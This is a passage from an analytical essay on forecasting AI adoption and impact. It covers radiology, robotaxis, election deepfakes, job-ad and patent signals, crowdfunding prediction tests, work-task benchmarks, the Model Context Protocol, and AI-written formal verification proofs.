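Hinton's advice looks much worse than his prediction. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55% since 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. There is now a shortage of radiologists, which would be worse if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice.

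One reason is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, though a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans. Another reason is the law. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

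Reading scans faster can also increase demand for them. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year. According to Mousa, no radiologists lost their jobs to digitization, because doctors ordered more scans once the results came back sooner. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

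An earlier episode in radiology shows why adoption does not prove that a technology matters. By 2010, US clinicians read about 74% of mammograms with computer-aided detection, partly because Medicare paid extra for it. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted such software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. A forecaster who correctly predicted that most radiologists would soon use the technology would probably have been wrong to conclude that it would save many lives.

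According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and been wrong about the timing, though right about the direction. The case supports the view that people expect too much too soon, and the main error was in judging the consequences. The case is not quite settled, since Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which quotes him, disputes this and notes that only about half of US radiologists use AI at all.

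Gans thinks we should be more confident that AI will not displace workers in general because radiologists, whose job looked so vulnerable, have kept their jobs. That seems too strong, because if they kept them due to the rule about the final reading, their experience is a poor guide to occupations that have no such rule, like programming.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. He also expected private car ownership to almost disappear in major US cities by 2025. The same year, Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021.

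A more modest forecast, that the public could hail a driverless car by 2020, would have come true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened such a service in the Phoenix area in October 2020. As with Mullins's flying cars, forecasters were right that driverless cars would exist but wrong that they would be commonplace.

Robotaxis have since become common in some places. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). That is still only around 3% of the roughly 16 million rides a week that Lyft provided in 2024. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership has failed.

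Waymo's cars have lost access to some roads despite a good average safety record. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But in November, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Regulators have to worry about rare failures that every car in a fleet might repeat, and a low average crash rate does not rule those out.

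The service also has an economic problem that a test drive could not reveal. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo avoids part of the cost of a human driver, but it still has to get an empty car to the next customer.

Driverless cars are the clearest case here of people expecting too much too soon. Forecasts were mostly wrong about how widely and how soon people would use the cars. Someone who concluded from the missed deadlines of 2020 and 2021 that driverless taxis would never work would have made the opposite mistake, because the taxis were working within a few years.

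### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2024* in January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries held national elections. The experts it surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. The report warned that AI made convincing fakes easy to produce and that these fakes could seriously disrupt elections.

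The technology worked as the report expected. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. There was much less evidence of the predicted flood of effective deception. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. Half of the cases, such as a campaign's use of AI to translate a speech, were not meant to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year, though the company had an obvious interest in reporting a low number.

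The forecasters were right about the feasibility and performance of deepfakes but seem to have overestimated their consequences. They assumed that deceiving voters was hard mainly because convincing fakes were hard to make. But people who want to believe something about a politician will often accept a misleading caption or an old photograph, so a better fake adds little. This case supports the view that people expect too much, but it is weaker evidence than driverless cars because nobody measured how many votes deepfakes changed, and researchers can't easily see private messages. The finding also covers only the tools of 2024, which were worse than today's.

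The warnings may have helped prevent some of the harm they predicted. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal, and it later fined the consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million. Forecasts can affect what happens, because buyers who believe a forecast of success can help make it true and people who are warned of a harm can act to prevent it. Counting the deepfakes that appeared can't show how many there would have been without the warnings.

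## Early signs that an AI capability will be widely used

Most people who misjudged radiology, driverless cars and ChatGPT had a fair idea of what AI could do, but little evidence of what other people would do with it. Some of that evidence appears early, in job advertisements for new skills, executives' statements to investors about their plans, and customers' spending on new products. An early sign is useful only if it differs between technologies that later spread and those that don't, so researchers have to follow the failures too.

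### Job advertisements

In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) looked for early signs in the skills employers ask for. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is used in many industries, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Economists have usually identified these technologies decades late. Goldfarb and colleagues reasoned that firms have to hire people before they can do much with a new technology, so job advertisements should reveal firms' plans sooner than patents do.

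They analysed about 202 million US job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. They chose 21 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's hype-cycle charts and that the advertisements listed as skills. The list includes disappointments, though every technology on it had already excited somebody. They ranked the technologies on four measures:

- how evenly demand for the skill was spread across industries
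- the number of research jobs that asked for it
- the share of its advertisements that were for research jobs
- how evenly those research jobs were spread across industries.

In 2019 machine learning ranked near the top on all four. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications did well on most of them, while 3D printing, nanotechnology and blockchain looked unlikely to become general-purpose technologies in their current form.

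That ranking looks good now, but many economists already expected machine learning to be important by 2019. Machine learning would have failed a harder test using the 2010 figures, because demand was still concentrated in a few industries and only telecommunications stood out. The commercial promise of deep learning, the method behind most later progress, became clear only in 2012, so employers in 2010 had little reason to advertise for skills in it.

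Even the 2019 figures contained little sign that ChatGPT was coming. Goldfarb and colleagues found six data technologies that often appeared in the same job advertisements. Only natural language processing showed no features of a general-purpose technology when considered alone. But more than half of the advertisements that listed it also listed machine learning, and Goldfarb and colleagues judged the six technologies as a group.

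Patents were the only later outcome used to test the measures based on job advertisements. The measures helped predict how many patents each technology would have five years later, even after allowing for its earlier patents. They were less good at predicting how many different patent classes it would appear in, and that result disappeared at six years. Patents record inventions rather than use, so these results don't show that job advertisements can predict how widely people will use a technology.

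The method also can't assess mobile phones or tablets, because employers don't list them as specific skills. That is a serious gap, since forecasters underestimated mobile phones for years. A chatbot that anyone can use without training might also rarely appear in job advertisements. Forecasters also can't use breadth to predict timing. In Lightcast's *What Job Postings Tell Us About AI's Future*, Goldfarb expects the big productivity gains from AI writing to come once industries work out what to do differently with it, but he said he had "no idea" when that would be.

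### Patents and calls with investors

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, traced far more technologies, but mostly ones that had already succeeded. They started with two-word phrases from about three million US patents and discarded any that were in use before 1970. They kept only phrases from heavily cited patents, used Wikipedia to remove those that named problems or management ideas, and then required several years of rapid growth in patents. This left 1,286 technologies, which they looked for in about 200 million job advertisements and 321,373 calls between listed companies and their investors.

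The technologies that executives discussed most on investor calls also appeared most often in job advertisements. The 276 technologies that came up in more than 100 calls accounted for about 77% of the advertisements that mentioned any of the 1,286 on the list. This doesn't establish that investor calls are an early sign of use, because the comparison adds up mentions over many overlapping years and can't show whether the talk or the hiring came first. A technology that companies discussed eagerly for two years and then abandoned might also never have made the list, because its patents would have attracted too few citations.

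The study is more useful for estimating how long diffusion takes. By its measure, patenting in machine learning took off in 1994. Sixteen years later, Goldfarb and colleagues' data still showed demand for it in only a few industries. For the average technology, the geographic concentration of jobs fell by 18.5% in the first decade. At that pace, jobs would take more than 50 years to spread fully across the United States.

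About 57% of the first jobs involving a new technology required a college degree, and that share fell by roughly 0.23 percentage points a year. A shift towards less skilled jobs could be a sign that a technology is moving from its developers to its users. To find out whether the shift predicts wide use, researchers would have to look for it in technologies that failed.

### Predicting which products people will fund

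Customers' spending is more direct evidence than executives' plans. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether people or language models could predict which products customers would pay for. The study used 30 US technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the results.

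The models and the people all worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. The models compared every pair of projects twice, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, while three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues registered the predictions before the fundraising ended.

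| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column divides the money raised by a forecaster's five favourite projects by the money raised by the five most successful ones. The managers ranked the projects little better than chance, yet they picked out most of the big successes. The best investor ranked the projects better overall but missed more of the big successes. The last column is more relevant to judging which technologies will matter, since the top five projects raised about 88% of all the money. But it is also the easiest to score well on by luck, because one project raised about two-fifths of the top five's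 total.

Picking the best of about 20 models after the results are known overstates how good that model is. But the average correlation across 19 of them was 0.51, slightly above the best investor's. The difference between the best model and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and three investors are too few to represent the profession. In a second round with 26 projects and no human forecasters, the models' correlations were somewhat lower.

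Csaszar and colleagues show that some models are good at predicting early demand from a short product description. But the outcome was only weeks away, and backers were paying for products they had not yet used, so a product could raise a lot of money and then go unused. A better test for AI would have models and people rank new AI products at launch, then compare those rankings with how many customers still used each product two years later.

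### Tests based on paid work

Benchmark designers have tried to make AI scores more informative about use by taking tasks from real jobs, but the results depend heavily on which tasks they choose. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) compares two such tests from 2025. On OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, AI beat human experts more than half the time in some occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of complex freelance projects, AI agents could complete fewer than 3%. Today's models would do better on both, but a forecaster in 2025 could have predicted rapid change from GDPval and hardly any from the Remote Labor Index.

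One way to avoid picking tasks by hand is to start from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, matched about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to O\*NET's 2,087 work activities. They found enough suitable questions for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. To cover the rest, they had a language model play workers in each occupation and write questions those workers might ask. Producing their questions cost less than $1,000, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for the GDPval benchmark. They admit that GDPval's questions are better.

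Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time a chatbot could save on each task. They had a model simulate the worker, break the task into steps, and estimate the time each step would take with and without AI. For a restaurant host who takes reservations, an older method that rates the task as a whole gave a saving of 80–100%. The step-by-step method gave no more than 25%, because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's systems can do little with the waiting list.

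By this method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Wan and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude usage to check whether people were already using AI for those tasks. Of the 7,159 tasks with a predicted saving of at least a quarter, 1,478 (21%) had noticeable use. So did 539 tasks with smaller predicted savings. If the comparison covered nearly all of O\*NET's tasks, those 539 were about 5% of the tasks with smaller predicted savings, so tasks with larger predicted savings were roughly four times as likely to have noticeable use.

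The association is real, but it isn't a forecast, because the estimates and the data on use describe roughly the same period. The unused 79% could be the tasks people will use AI for next, or tasks for which the simulated workers' estimates were too optimistic. A task also counts as used only if it makes up at least 0.0025% of work conversations with Claude, so a task that few people do could fall short even if all of them used AI for it. Wan and colleagues leave it to others to test whether their measures predict employment, wages or productivity.

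Somerstep and colleagues measured both adoption and capability, but their data can't show whether one predicts the other. For adoption, they matched about 790,000 work-related conversations, many of them with older models, to O\*NET tasks. For capability, they tested one model, Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 workplace requests in nine occupations. They chose these occupations partly because the conversations often involved them, which left no low-adoption occupations for comparison. Kimi also generated the requests and simulated the software tools and the user. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and usually got the overall order of the work right even when it got details wrong.

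A proper test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could record Wan and colleagues' current estimates for the unused tasks and check in two years which of those tasks people had started using AI for. They should compare the estimates with a simple rule, such as predicting that AI will spread first to tasks similar to those people already use it for. If the estimates were no more accurate than that rule, they would add little to existing data on use.

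### The Model Context Protocol

Wan and colleagues found that private data and companies' own software systems were among the main obstacles to AI saving more time, ranking behind physical work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a complement to AI models meant to help with the software obstacle. It is a common set of rules for connecting models to outside tools such as databases, calendars and code repositories.

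Suppose five AI products each need to work with 200 tools. Without a standard, developers might have to build 1,000 separate connections. With one, they only need to add support for the standard once to each product and each tool, or 205 times in total. The standard also has an indirect network effect, because each tool that supports it makes it more useful to the makers of AI products, and each AI product that supports it gives toolmakers another reason to adopt it.

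The best early sign that MCP would be widely used came in 2025, when OpenAI announced support for it in March and Google followed in April. In late 2024 it was still reasonable to doubt that MCP would catch on, because a new standard from one company is of limited use if rivals prefer their own, and the quality of the design couldn't show what those rivals would do. The announcements were stronger evidence than praise from developers, because both companies were giving up a chance to make customers depend on their own standard. They still didn't prove wide use, since supporting a standard takes a large company very little effort.

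By 2026 MCP was common enough for Somerstep and colleagues to build their whole test around it, using 100 servers, which are programs that connect tools to a model through MCP, and more than 1,000 tools. They also found that the available servers covered at most 33% of the workplace software in O\*NET, so an AI agent that relied only on those servers could not have used most of the types of software that American workers use.

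A count of MCP servers can mislead in the same way as a count of new apps, because many may have no regular users. A more informative measure would be how many companies let an AI agent use MCP to make changes in systems they depend on, such as payroll, and still do so a year later. These companies have probably already dealt with permissions, security and staff training.

### Proofs that software will not crash

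AI-written proofs about software are a good case for applying these signs, because the capability is impressive but nobody yet knows how much people will use it. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every allowed input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

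Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests software libraries by feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these tests, Claude proved the program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system.

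Such proofs clearly take less effort than they once did, but it is hard to say how much less. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In CompCert, a verified compiler, the proofs were eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). When AI was less advanced, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude could complete many complex steps of a proof but needed an expert to manage it. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives a total that works out at about 1.5 million lines for each of the 123 libraries. These examples don't form a trend line, because the seL4 team proved much more about its program than that it would not crash. Measuring the trend would require knowing how much effort the same proof took at several dates.

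In December 2025, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gave a good reason to expect cheaper proofs to spread. As AI writes more code, there are too few people to review it, so they need a way to trust it without reading all of it. Proofs could meet that need. Nonsense in an AI-written proof does little harm, because a small, reliable checker rejects the proof and makes the AI try again.

Several complements are still missing, most importantly a precise statement of what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing these statements and modelling the system correctly. Their employer sells such services, but the argument is sound. Anthropic and Theorem partly avoided the problem by turning existing tests into statements to prove, which works for "does not crash" but not for "calculates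 the tax correctly". *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that programmers need tools that fit into their normal work, and that projects need definite plans for adopting verified code.

Open-source maintainers also need time to handle the results. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. A proof could create a similar burden, because it covers one version of a program and someone has to update it when the code changes. AI may be able to make those updates, but a maintainer would still have to decide whether to delay a release when the proof fails.

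The early users are mostly people who build AI or verification tools. Tolmach and Klaus mention the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who had a model formalize some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) names other enthusiasts at AI coding companies, along with several start-ups, and concludes that AI has already made formal verification mainstream. That seems premature. A bank or medical device maker that paid for proofs year after year would be better evidence than many AI companies trying them on their own code.

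Network effects should not be much of an obstacle, since a proof is useful even if nobody else has one. A proof about a popular library can also help people prove things about the programs that use it, so there is probably an indirect network effect. The largest benefits may come late, because a system with one verified library can still fail through errors in its other code.

The proofs may not matter much, mainly because they may not cover the faults people most want to avoid. A program that never crashes can still show one customer's records to another, and Keles, who is very optimistic about verification, stresses that verified systems can still have bugs. Users may also care only about the bugs that Claude finds while attempting a proof. AI-assisted verification might then become a popular way to find bugs, even if few people finish or maintain the proofs.

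A question that would settle this needs to measure both use and effect. It could start with the 100 projects in OSS-Fuzz that the most other software depends on as of 1 January 2027, and ask:

1. On 31 December 2028, will the maintainers of at least 20 of these projects require a current, machine-checked proof that their code has no memory errors before each release?
2. If so, will newly reported memory-safety flaws in those projects fall at least twice as far, as a ratio, as in the other projects between 2025–2026 and 2029–2030?

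For example, if flaws in the other projects fell to 80% of their earlier number, flaws in the projects with proofs would have to fall to 40% or less. The first part requires a decision by maintainers, so an AI company could not produce a "yes" just by publishing more proofs. The second part accounts for better bug-finding tools by comparing two groups that both benefit from them, though maintainers who adopt proofs may also be more careful in other ways. If the answer to the first part is "yes" and the answer to the second is "no", proofs will have become widely used with little benefit, as computer-aided detection did in mammography.
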